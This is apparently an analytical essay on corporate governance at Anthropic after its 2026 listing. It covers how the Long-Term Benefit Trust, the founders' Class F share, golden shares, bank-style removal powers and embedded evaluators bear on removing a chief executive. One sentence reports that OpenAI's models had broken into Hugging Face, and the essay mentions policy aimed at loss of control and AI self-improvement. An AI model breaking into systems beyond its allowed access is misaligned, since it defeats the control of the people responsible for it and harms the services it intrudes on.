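The empty seat therefore leaves the trust dependent on a founder's cooperation. With four directors it could call a valid meeting and win whatever the founders did, but with three it needs either Dario Amodei or Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, to leave the meeting. Abstaining is not enough, because three votes are one short of a majority when six directors are present.

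Before the listing, the charter gave the chief executive a casting vote when the directors tied. It is unclear whether the new charter kept it. The casting vote hardly matters for a dismissal because, as loops notes, the chief executive could not use it where he had a conflict of interest, and a tied motion fails anyway. It would matter much more for other decisions, such as whether to release a model. With the fourth trust seat empty, it would let Amodei and two allies win a 3–3 split.

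The trust can solve the problem by electing a fourth director. It left the seat empty for more than five months in 2026, which suggests that the trustees did not expect a close vote or that suitable people were hard to find. Anyone running a company that competes with Anthropic or buys a lot from it would be an awkward choice, and a growing share of the people qualified to be directors run such companies.

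The founders might also be able to amend the bylaws to raise the number of directors who must agree to remove the chief executive. Unless Anthropic's charter prevents it, the Founder LLC's 50.1% would be enough to adopt a bylaw requiring six of seven. The trust's directors could challenge this bylaw in the Court of Chancery, or repeal it if the charter gives them that power. Such changes can go unnoticed for months, as OpenAI's two-thirds bylaw did. Enlarging the board would not help the founders, because the prospectus says that Class T directors make up a majority of its authorised members.

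### Whether the dismissal would last

Amodei would remain a director and a member of the Founder LLC. At Meta or SpaceX, a founder in that position could elect a new board and get his job back. At Anthropic the founders' votes fill only three of seven seats, so he would need at least one of the trust's directors to change sides, and one would be enough after a 4–3 vote. Sutskever changed sides within three days at OpenAI, under pressure that Anthropic's directors would probably also face. But the trust could replace a director who changed sides, whereas nobody outside OpenAI's board could replace its directors in 2023.

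Anthropic is also less exposed to a sudden loss of money than OpenAI, Uber or WeWork were. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale of shares alongside it, while about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the year from 30 September 2026. Even without any revenue, the proceeds would cover commitments at that pace for about 20 months, so a new chief executive would not have to raise cash from investors immediately.

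Suppliers still have some leverage. Seven technology companies bought the privately sold shares, and five of them already provide Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Suppliers' contracts also determine when Anthropic can draw further financing and what happens if it misses rent. Zinner notes that having these rights doesn't mean any supplier has used them to pressure the company. Before November 2023, Microsoft hadn't used its position at OpenAI that way either.

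Staff may be the greater risk. Because the company is listed, a dismissal can't cancel a planned share sale, as one threatened to do at OpenAI, but employees can watch their shares lose value in real time. Several co-founders lead parts of the company's research or business. If four or five of them left with Amodei, the board would have to replace the chief executive and most of the senior team at once.

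### Removing Amodei as a director

The trust has no say over Amodei's board seat, which is one of three filled by the general vote. Removing him takes a majority of those votes, and the Founder LLC has 50.1%, so he could keep his seat even if every public shareholder voted against him. The company warned buyers in its first public prospectus that they generally could not affect a vote or an election "regardless of how they vote".

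Only the other founders can remove him. If all seven vote and he has three allies, including his sister, the four of them are a majority and he is safe. If he has only two allies, the other four founders can direct the Class F share against him. If three vote for him, three vote against him and one abstains, neither side has a majority of the seven, so the Class F votes follow the Class A votes and the other shareholders decide.

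This means that public shareholders could gain influence mainly if the founders split. The arrangement is unusual, and it limits how far one founder can dominate the company. Amodei is in a weaker position than Zuckerberg or Musk, who need no one's agreement. But the founders are friends who have worked together for years, and two of them are siblings. Most people don't have overseers like these in mind when a chief executive says that others can remove him.

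The arrangement also lets the founders give away their wealth without losing control. Each has pledged to donate 80% of their shares. Each founder's roughly 240 million Class A shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price, so the seven pledges total about $110 billion. Zuckerberg tried to combine such giving with control in his failed 2016 plan. The Class F share combines them more completely. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% and keep a say over the controlling vote.

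Amodei also votes the Anthropic shares of two charities, which have given him proxies they cannot revoke, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. These votes make a difference only when the founders disagree, but they would matter much more if the Class F share came to an end.

### The seat that the trust shares with the staff

One of the trust's four seats is for a "designated" director. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), the board's nominating committee can object when the trust appoints this director or removes them without cause. If it objects, the employees vote on the decision. Zinner, who read the final prospectus, confirms that one seat needs additional approval.

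Rijo reports that employees vote through Class E shares, which they lose if they join a competitor. Co-founders receive none, so they cannot take part in the staff vote. However, one co-founder, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee, which has a say at an earlier stage in who the trust may appoint. Stock exchange rules normally require this committee to consist of independent directors, but they exempt companies in which one holder controls the election of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and that it used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

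She is only one member, and she might step aside if her brother's job were at stake. But a dispute over the designated director could come weeks before anyone openly proposed dismissing her brother, and during that dispute she could argue that she had no conflict of interest.

Consider what happens if the trustees want Amodei to go and the designated director disagrees. The trust has three votes on the board and the founders have three, so the designated director decides. The trustees could try to replace that director:

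1. The trust votes to remove the designated director without cause. (Disagreeing about the chief executive would probably not count as cause.)

2. The nominating committee refuses its approval.

3. The employees vote. If they support the committee, the director stays and Amodei keeps his job.

4. If they support the trust, it can remove the director, but the committee can object again when the trust names a replacement.

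In practice the staff would be voting on Amodei. TechCrunch's report compares this with OpenAI, where employees forced the board to take Altman back, and suggests that Anthropic has formalized this kind of staff power. A formal vote happens before the dismissal, so the company avoids going through one chief executive after another in a week. Employees can also hear both sides, and nobody has to threaten to resign. But the trust could not act quickly, and a chief executive who learned of the plan would have time to campaign among people whose pay and promotion depend on the company's managers.

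If the designated seat is the empty one, the committee could delay the trust even in filling it. The other three seats have no such condition, and the trust can replace the directors in them at any time. Prudent trustees would therefore settle who the designated director is while relations with the founders are good.

### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, after a search of about a year. Anthropic's founders were on that board, so they helped pick their own overseers. The trustees now choose their successors, and Anthropic has said they do this "in consultation with" the company. Zinner reports that under the listed company's rules, a majority of the trustees appoints new ones and gives the nominating committee advance notice. Because the rules require only notice and not consent, on paper the founders can no longer stop an appointment.

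Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed without limit. Short terms make it easy to drop a trustee who has stopped attending, but a trustee who wants to confront the company also needs the support of most colleagues every year to stay. One of the five seats was vacant at the time of the final prospectus, leaving four trustees who could split evenly. A tie results in no action, which favors the current chief executive.

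Turnover among the trustees has been high. Of the original five, only Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained in October 2026, as chair. The OpenAI Foundation appointed another of the five, Paul Christiano, to its board this September. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a lawyer who joined the trust later, has also left. The other trustees are now Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, who joined in June; and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, whose appointment Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

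They are eminent and do not need Anthropic's approval, and Bernanke has experience of making unpopular decisions with trillions of dollars at stake. But none of them made their name in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees like these would probably notice if a chief executive lied to the board or enriched himself. They might find it harder to tell whether a decision to train or release a model was reckless, and would have to rely on advisers or on the company's account.

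The trustees do have some sources of information. Under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic had to tell the trust in advance about certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else or selling a majority of the shares. The trustees also advise the board and contribute a closing commentary to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). The company plans to publish the report every year, which would give the trustees a regular chance to criticise the company in public.

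### What it would take to end the trust

The charter gives the Class T share its right to elect directors, and a separate trust agreement governs the trustees who hold the share. Before the listing, the charter required the trust's consent, as well as large majorities of several classes of shares, to convert Class T into ordinary stock. Any means of overriding the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement, as loops inferred. Anthropic kept that agreement private until 26 October 2026, when the company filed it with the prospectus as exhibit 99.1. The founders' agreement is exhibit 99.2.

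TechCrunch reported the next day that the trust would continue until 85% of ordinary shareholders voted to end it, or until the trust decided to wind up and the board agreed. The effect of the 85% threshold depends heavily on whether the Founder LLC's votes count towards it. TechCrunch mentioned the threshold when describing what happens after the founders' control has ended, when there would be no Class F votes to count. It is less clear how the rule works before then.

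Suppose that Class F does count. The founders have 50.1% of the votes, so everyone else together has 49.9% and can never reach 85%. No one could end the trust without the founders. With them, the fraction of Class A votes needed is

(0.85 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501) ≈ 0.70

or about 70%. If only Class A counts, the figure is 85%, and anyone with more than 15% of the class can block the vote.

The founders could come close to that on their own. The seven of them own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly a tenth of the company. Amazon, Google and a charitable fund that Anthropic set up hold about a third of the company in Class N shares, so Class A makes up at most about two thirds, and the founders hold at least around 14% of it. With Amodei's proxies, the founders might be able to block a vote even without Class F, at least until they have given away most of their shares.

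| | Class F counts | Only Class A counts |
|---|---|---|
| Can the founders block the end of the trust? | Yes, alone | Nearly, and perhaps alone until they give their shares away |
| Class A votes needed if the founders want to end it | About 70% | 85% |
| Can outside investors end it against the founders' wishes? | No | Only if nearly all of them vote for it |

Under both readings, the trust is well protected against investors. If Class F counts, the trust is less protected against founders who have turned against it, because they would start with most of the votes they needed. They would still have to persuade the holders of about 65% of the Class A shares they don't own. That would be hard when many small shareholders never vote, assuming the 85% is a share of all existing votes and not only of those cast. But shareholders who expected the trust to hold back profitable products would have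 a reason to help the founders.

The 85% threshold also seems to result from the increase that the trust's designers promised. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives an earlier threshold of 75%, which applied until November 2025 and excluded non-voting shares. Its entry relies on an automated check by a language model, so the figure is tentative. The same check indicates a second route, through majorities of the founders and the preferred shareholders. If that is right, the early trust depended heavily on the founders' goodwill.

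### What happens when the founders leave

The Class F share has no expiry date. It ends if the LLC includes fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The founders can also choose to end it from ten years after the listing, but this option does not limit their control as a sunset clause would, because they decide whether to use it.

The 90-day rule limits how long the arrangement can last, since the seven founders cannot stay forever. But as founders leave, power becomes more concentrated. A majority of the remaining founders controls the votes, so when three are left, two of them can direct 50.1% of the general vote. If the Amodeis are two of the three, brother and sister would together control that share.

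It also matters whether a founder dismissed by the board stays in the LLC. If he does, he can still help elect three directors and oppose his successor for years. If dismissal ends his membership, the share works a little like a departure clause, and each dismissal brings the founders' control closer to ending.

Once Class F is gone, Class A holders elect the three directors that the founders used to choose. The board then becomes a classified board, so only two or three of its seven seats would come up for election each year. KSL observes that large American companies have mostly moved to electing all their directors every year. With a classified board, shareholders could normally remove a director only for cause, so a founder who had kept his seat would be harder for them to remove between elections than before. The trust would need a charter clause to keep its power to remove directors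 without cause.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The trustees' expertise and the way they pick each other would then matter far more than they do now.

Anthropic has also planned for the trust's disappearance. According to KSL, even if the Class T share passed to somebody with no duty to the mission, the company's rules would still require directors to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose. This protection is weak because Delaware law gives directors wide freedom in balancing that purpose against profit, and only shareholders can sue.

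### Is the trust powerless?

In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2024), who follows AI companies' safety commitments, questioned whether the trust mattered at all. The trust agreement was still private, and he pointed out that the public knew little about its terms. Anthropic and the trust's designers had said that a supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but not how large the supermajority had to be. If a few big investors could form that supermajority, the trust would have power only as long as they approved of what it did.

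He also singled out the designers' statement that the company, and groups of long-standing shareholders with large enough holdings, could enforce the trust agreement. "I don't know what this means," he wrote. A commenter replied that the clause was reasonable. Ordinary trusts have beneficiaries who can sue a trustee for neglecting them, but a trust set up to serve a purpose has none, so its agreement must give somebody else the right to sue. The commenter worried instead that a private voting agreement among shareholders might dictate how the trust used its Class T shares. Two years later loops made the same point and asked Anthropic to publish both agreements.

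Pressure for disclosure grew as the listing approached. On 22 October 2026, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. Anthropic published the trust agreement four days later.

The filings undercut much of Stein-Perlman's case. A few investors could not come close to meeting the 85% threshold, and the two largest hold shares with no general vote. The trust also received its majority of seats earlier than the 2023 plan required. It clearly has some power to resist shareholders who want more profit and less caution.

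There is now more reason to doubt the trust's power over the founders. When Stein-Perlman wrote, the founders had no special class of shares. They now control three seats and most of the general vote, and Mowshowitz thinks that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. They can do so on the designated seat, which the trust needs for a majority, but not on the trust's other three seats.

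Publishing the agreements was valuable in itself, because outsiders have little reason to rely on a commitment they cannot read, even if its terms are excellent. For three years, nobody outside Anthropic could say who could change the trust's rules, which was one of the questions in the first section. The timing reflects less well on Anthropic, which disclosed the terms when it was preparing to sell shares to the public rather than when critics first asked.

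### Do the founders' votes protect the mission?

In its prospectus, which Reuters saw in September, Anthropic defends the Class F share by saying that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026)). Investors may well become impatient. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to spend its first years on the stock market asking them to wait while it burns billions of dollars.

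The trust alone would not provide complete protection because, although it fills a majority of the board, Class T has no vote on matters that go to all shareholders. Without Class F, investors could elect the other three directors, vote on proposals that embarrass the company, and perhaps use their power over the bylaws to obstruct a board they disliked. A founder majority closes these gaps. Anyone who approved of Amodei's decision to withhold Mythos, at a cost to the business, has some reason to want these gaps closed.

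But Anthropic could have closed them by giving the 50.1% to the trust. That would have kept investors out just as effectively, without protecting the founders' board seats. The objection is that a handful of trustees who choose one another would then control the entire company, and no one could correct them. With the power split, selling or merging the company requires the agreement of both the founders and the trust's directors. This objection has some merit, especially when the trustees know less about AI than the people they oversee.

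It does not justify every part of the arrangement. A check on the trust does not require Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, to sit on the nominating committee, and the founders do not need the power to change the bylaws on dismissal. They could give up both with almost no harm to the mission. She could leave the committee, and the founders could promise in a binding agreement with the trust that the Founder LLC will never vote to raise the number of directors needed to dismiss a chief executive. The trust could fill its fourth seat and keep a candidate ready for the next vacancy. Until it has four directors on the board, Dario Amodei's statement that the trust can remove him is true only if he is willing to leave the room for the vote.

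## Golden shares and removal powers held by governments

Anthropic's trust exercises its power over the board through a single share. Governments have held similar shares since the 1980s, when Britain began selling state-owned companies and kept a *golden share* in many of them. A golden share has little or no economic value, but the company's constitution gives its holder a veto or another special power. Golden shares are rare in the United States and more common in Europe, according to S&P Global.

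### Why most golden shares cannot remove anyone

A typical British golden share protected a list of clauses in the company's constitution. The company could not change any of them without the written consent of the share's holder, usually a government minister. One of these clauses often barred any investor from owning more than 15% of the shares.

Ministers wanted to prevent unwelcome buyers from taking over these companies while leaving the managers free to run them. A right to dismiss the managers would have defeated the second aim, and investors would probably have paid less for the shares. The holder of an ordinary golden share can therefore block a sale but has no say in who runs the company. The golden share may make a chief executive's job more secure, because a cap on shareholdings stops a bidder from buying the company and replacing its management.

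A government can also give up its veto. The British government's golden share in the carmaker Jaguar was supposed to prevent a takeover until the end of 1990, but ministers waived it in 1989 and Ford bought the company.

To make a founder removable, a golden share would need three rights:

1. A right to call a vote. Otherwise the holder has to wait for the board or the next annual meeting. A founder with most of the votes would still win, so on its own this right only forces a public argument.

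2. A right to dismiss. The charter could let the holder dismiss the chief executive directly, which Delaware law seems to permit. To remove a director, the share would need enough votes to beat everyone else. If all the other shares have 10 billion votes, it needs just over 10 billion on that question.

3. A veto over changes to either right, including changes made through a merger, a new class of shares or a move to another state. The veto should also cover rehiring.

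### The Reuters Founders Share

The news agency Reuters had a golden share that came close to including the second right. In 1941 its owners adopted a set of principles to protect its independence. The first, which The Baron (2013) quotes, is that the company must never pass into the hands of "any one interest, group or faction". When Reuters went public in 1984, a new company, the Reuters Founders Share Company, received a single Founders Share. According to a history by Thomson Reuters, the share let this company limit any shareholder to 15% and veto certain changes to Reuters' constitution. Its directors, known as trustees, had to use these powers to uphold the principles.

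The trustees had a stronger power if they believed that somebody was seeking or had gained control of Reuters. They could then cast enough votes to pass or defeat any resolution at a general meeting, according to The Fiscal Times' *Factbox*. British shareholders can remove a director by ordinary resolution, so the trustees could in principle have replaced the whole board. But they could not have used these votes to remove a bad chief executive when nobody threatened Reuters' independence.

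In May 2007, Thomson, a Canadian information company, agreed to buy Reuters for $17.6 billion. The Thomson family's holding company, Woodbridge, would own about 53% of the merged group, which conflicted with the first principle. The trustees approved the deal that month, before the competition authorities had ruled on it (Wardell, *Reuters OKs $17.6 billion takeover by Thomson*). The deal closed in April 2008.

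The trustees could defend the decision with another of their principles, the fifth, which requires the company to spare no effort to develop its business and keep its leading position. Thomson Reuters still publishes it. Wardell noted that the merger would put the new group slightly ahead of Bloomberg, then the market leader. The trustees' chairman, Pehr Gyllenhammar, argued that the merger would make Reuters stronger and its future more secure. The trustees had to choose between an independent Reuters that might fall behind and a larger one with a controlling owner.

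The trustees obtained three safeguards. Thomson Reuters, the merged group, adopted the Reuters Trust Principles and gave the trustees new Founders Shares. Woodbridge is exempt from the limit on holdings only while the Thomson family controls it. Woodbridge also promised to use its votes to support the principles. A 2008 Thomson Reuters filing lists the contracts behind the arrangement, including a "Reuters Trust Principles Support Agreement".

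These safeguards protect the principles but do not make the controlling owner removable. Woodbridge can elect the board with its own votes, and if it broke its promise, the trustees would have to enforce the contract. The trustees still have some power over a sale. Their chairman in 2013, Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, told The Baron that he would recommend using the Founders Share to stop the company from selling its editorial business.

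Even that power came into question during a reorganisation. The merged group at first had two parent companies, one British and one Canadian, with a Founders Share in each. In 2009 it decided to give up its London listing and cancel the British share. Michael Reupke, a former editor-in-chief, drew attention to the plan, and his successor David Schlesinger replied that the trustees would continue (The Baron's *Reuters trustees to continue after de-listing* (2009)), which they did through the Canadian share.

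Reuters' trustees were eminent and did not have to fear dismissal by the company. According to Thomson Reuters' *The Trustees*, they number between 14 and 18 and are chosen through a nomination committee. Yet the commercial case persuaded them to approve the kind of control they existed to prevent. Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's Foundation could face a similar choice if investors or suppliers argued that the company could keep up with its competitors only if the rules changed.

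### The president's share in US Steel

Nippon Steel of Japan completed its purchase of US Steel for nearly $15 billion in June 2025, after agreeing to give the American government a golden share. The law firm Cravath describes it as a single Class G share that the government cannot sell or transfer and that carries no economic benefit. Without the president's consent, US Steel may not:

- move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or change its name
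- reincorporate outside the United States
- transfer production or jobs abroad
- close factories, with some exceptions
- reduce the investment it has promised

Fortune (2025) took the first four items from a social media post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Another law firm, Weil, lists the investment commitment and a right to appoint one independent director.

The charter gives these powers to Donald Trump by name. While he is president, the company needs written consent from him or his designee. Under any other president, the powers pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments. Spotlight PA (2025) quotes this wording alongside a White House statement that the share is "not granted to Trump specifically". Another clause, printed in Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy*, forbids the company to get around the consent rights "by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise".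 A share meant to keep a founder removable could use that clause almost unchanged.

The government has already threatened to use the share. In September 2025 US Steel told workers at Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel slabs there. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lutnick called the chief executive, David Burritt, and told him Trump would use the golden share to block the plan. The company reversed its decision.

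Two months later Trump wrote to the company to name William Kimmitt, a Commerce Department official, as his designee. He also used the letter to exercise his right to elect a director, and gave that seat to a second Commerce official (AIST's *Trump Appoints Two Commerce Officials to Oversee U.S. Steel Golden Share Agreement* (2025)). One director can argue for dismissing Burritt, the chief executive, but needs most of the others to agree. The share therefore gives the president a great deal of influence over Burritt's decisions but no power to remove him.

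### What European law allows

A European government that wanted a share of this kind would have to satisfy the Court of Justice of the European Union. The court treats a state's special rights in a company as a restriction on the free movement of capital, because they can discourage investors from other countries. The state must show that the rights serve an important public interest, such as security, and go no further than necessary.

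Two judgments of 4 June 2002 illustrate the test. France had a golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine that required the minister's approval before any investor's stake could exceed certain levels. The court struck it down because investors could not tell when the minister would refuse. The court let Belgium keep its golden shares in two energy companies because the minister's powers were limited. The minister could only object to particular decisions after the company had taken them, and had to do so within a short deadline. The minister also had to give reasons linked to energy supply and might have to defend the objection in court.

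The Volkswagen case comes closer to removal because it concerned seats on the board. A German law of 1960 let the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony each appoint two members of the supervisory board as long as they owned any shares. The law also capped every shareholder's votes at 20% and raised the majority needed for major decisions from 75% to 80%, so Lower Saxony could block them with its stake of about 20%.

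In 2007 the court ruled against the cap, the appointment rights and the 80% rule. Germany repealed the first two but kept the 80% rule. The European Commission sued again and asked for fines, but in 2013 the court sided with Germany. It held that its earlier judgment had condemned the 80% rule only in combination with the cap. Lower Saxony therefore kept its veto.

A European state could probably defend a right to dismiss the head of an AI company only if the law set out the grounds in advance and let a court review the decision. The US Steel share would have trouble meeting this test because the published wording doesn't limit Trump's reasons for refusing consent. These rules bind states, so a private trust or foundation with a golden share would not normally have to meet them.

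### Regulators that can remove an individual

Public regulators in other industries can dismiss executives without owning any share. Three such powers are well established.

| Power | What the authority must show | Who decides | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal order against a banker, 12 U.S.C. 1818(e) (US) | Misconduct, harm or personal gain, and serious personal fault | The bank regulator, after a hearing; an appeals court can review it | Dozens of orders a year |
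| Withdrawal of approval, or a ban, in finance (UK) | The person is not "fit and proper" for the role | The financial regulators; a tribunal can review it | Tens of bans in a typical year, mostly outside the large banks |
| Ban on serving as a director or officer of a public company (US) | Securities fraud that shows "unfitness to serve" | A court, at the request of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), often by settlement | 124 people in the SEC's 2024 financial year |

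An American regulator must prove three things to remove a banker. First, the banker must have broken a law or an order, engaged in an unsafe practice or breached a duty to the bank. Second, the bank must have suffered damage or be likely to, its depositors must be at risk, or the banker must have gained from the misconduct. Third, the conduct must involve personal dishonesty or a "willful or continuing disregard" for the bank's safety. The regulator can suspend a banker at once if the bank or its depositors need protection, and the banker then has ten days to ask a court to lift the suspension.

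A removal order takes away a banker's job and any board seat. Unless the regulators agree otherwise, it also bars the banker from working at any insured bank and from voting for a bank's directors. A founder removed this way therefore cannot use their votes to regain their position, as founders usually do.

In Britain, a bank needs a regulator's approval before it appoints a senior manager, and it must review every year whether that person is still fit for the role. The regulators consider honesty, competence and financial soundness. This "fit and proper" test is broader than the American one and does not require proof of damage, so it would let a regulator act earlier but also leave more room for mistaken judgments.

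Heads of large banks have tended to leave before regulators formally ban them. John Stumpf resigned from Wells Fargo in October 2016 over millions of accounts that staff had opened without customers' permission, and a US regulator banned him from banking for life in January 2020. Jes Staley left Barclays in November 2021, after British regulators told the bank their preliminary findings about how he had described his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld his ban in June 2025. In Staley's case, at least, the regulators' findings led the board to act long before any order was issued. Stumpf left mainly because of public anger, and the ban only prevented his return.

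The SEC used its power against Musk in 2018. On 7 August he wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share and had "funding secured". The SEC sued him for fraud on 27 September, alleging that he had not discussed the key terms with any investor, and asked the court to bar him from running any public company. Tesla's shares fell by about 14% the next day, and he settled the day after that without admitting wrongdoing. He agreed to step down as chairman for at least three years. He and Tesla each paid $20 million, and the company had to add two independent directors and supervise his public statements.

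Musk remained chief executive and a director, so the settlement took away his least important position. A full ban might have hurt the investors the SEC was trying to protect, because many of them valued Tesla largely for Musk. The case still shows that an outside authority could take a position from a founder whom Tesla's board was unwilling to confront.

The SEC's power already covers the leaders of listed AI companies, including Amodei since November 2026, but it applies only to securities fraud. The SEC could ask a court to ban a chief executive who lied to investors about a model's safety, but not one who took a reckless risk and described it accurately to them.

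### What lawmakers could do about AI companies

The main proposals for regulating AI would give governments power over models. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests of the risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). Anthropic's accompanying proposal included fines based on a company's worldwide revenue that would rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026). A confidential draft that Politico obtained in October would allow a model to be blocked only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage (TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026)) or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

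Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further on 30 November. His outline for legislation has five elements:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.

2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. The government could block a release, and also internal training or use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

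3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.

4. A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help to build the next one.

5. Legislation would moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

Amodei also wants a defined administrative process for any decision to block a model, "to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

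OpenAI published its own proposal in June. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised it for specifying in detail how federal law would override state law, while leaving most of the methods and institutions for testing models to policymakers.

As published or reported, none of these proposals would let a government dismiss an executive. In an emergency, the power to block a model may matter more than the power to dismiss, because it can stop a dangerous act without an argument over who should run the company. But blocking leaves the same person in charge of the next model, and it works only on decisions the regulator knows about. The case for removal is therefore clearest when a chief executive repeatedly misleads the regulator. Fines are a weaker substitute for removal, because a founder with a small stake in the company bears little of the cost.

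A removal power for AI could copy the structure of the banking law. The regulator would have to prove that an executive had knowingly broken a safety rule or misled the authorities, that this had created a serious risk, and that the executive was personally at fault. Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto AI regulation.

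### What evaluators inside the companies can tell an overseer

Amodei's third element already exists in a voluntary form. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, workspace and access to its internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Most boards likewise understand their company's systems less well than their chief executives do.

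METR's first results would be useful to an overseer. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speedup came from using AI in research. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A director who heard only the company's assessment would not have known about that disagreement.

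Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. When a committee of the British parliament asked for the full text, Anthropic refused to provide it. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) conceded on the company's behalf that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

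The reason for secrecy does not apply to Anthropic's trustees or directors, who can promise to keep the material confidential. The company could commit to giving them every unredacted report and to letting METR speak to the trustees without managers in the room. This would take almost no effort and would help with the first section's fourth question, whether the overseer learns enough to act.

OpenAI's evaluators have less freedom. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. In November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people there for four months (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)), and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety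 research group, said only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and none can read internal staff messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

That last restriction matters most for removability. OpenAI's directors built their case against Altman in 2023 on what two senior colleagues told them in private, and a similar complaint would be unlikely to get through a channel that includes management. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something (Mowshowitz, 2026,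 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). An attentive director could learn something from such a refusal.

None of these evaluators can dismiss anyone. Amodei has compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's staff have close social ties to the industry. The first objection is correct and seems to me more serious. A bank has to take an examiner's questions seriously because the examiner reports to an agency that can remove the chief executive under section 1818(e). An evaluator at an AI company depends on the public, the board or the trustees to act on its report.

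### Could a government misuse the power?

Anthropic's dispute with the US government in early 2026 is relevant to proposals to give governments a removal power. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that the company let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on military systems.

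Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against the measures. She found that the government had probably punished the company for stating its views in public, which would violate the First Amendment. Anthropic also challenged a designation under a different law, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case.

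If Hegseth had been able to dismiss Amodei, he might well have tried. The government would have used a power meant to restrain a reckless founder against one who refused to remove safeguards. Even the threat of dismissal could have been enough, as a threat was at Granite City. Someone who thinks governments are as likely as companies to misuse powerful AI has good reason to prefer trustees, despite their weaknesses.

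Supporters of a public power can reply that neither the defence department nor the president should hold it. An agency that does not buy AI systems would have less reason to punish a company for refusing a contract. If the law required proof of personal fault, refusing to sell a product for a particular use would not qualify. A court could review the evidence, and Lin's ruling suggests that judges are willing to rule against the government in a case like this. Bank regulators have had such a power for decades and do not seem to have made a habit of using it to punish bankers for their political views.

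This reply is persuasive about the legal test but less so about the agency's independence. In 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without alleging wrongdoing, and the Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect while it considered her case. A president who can replace the regulators may be able to influence whom they remove.

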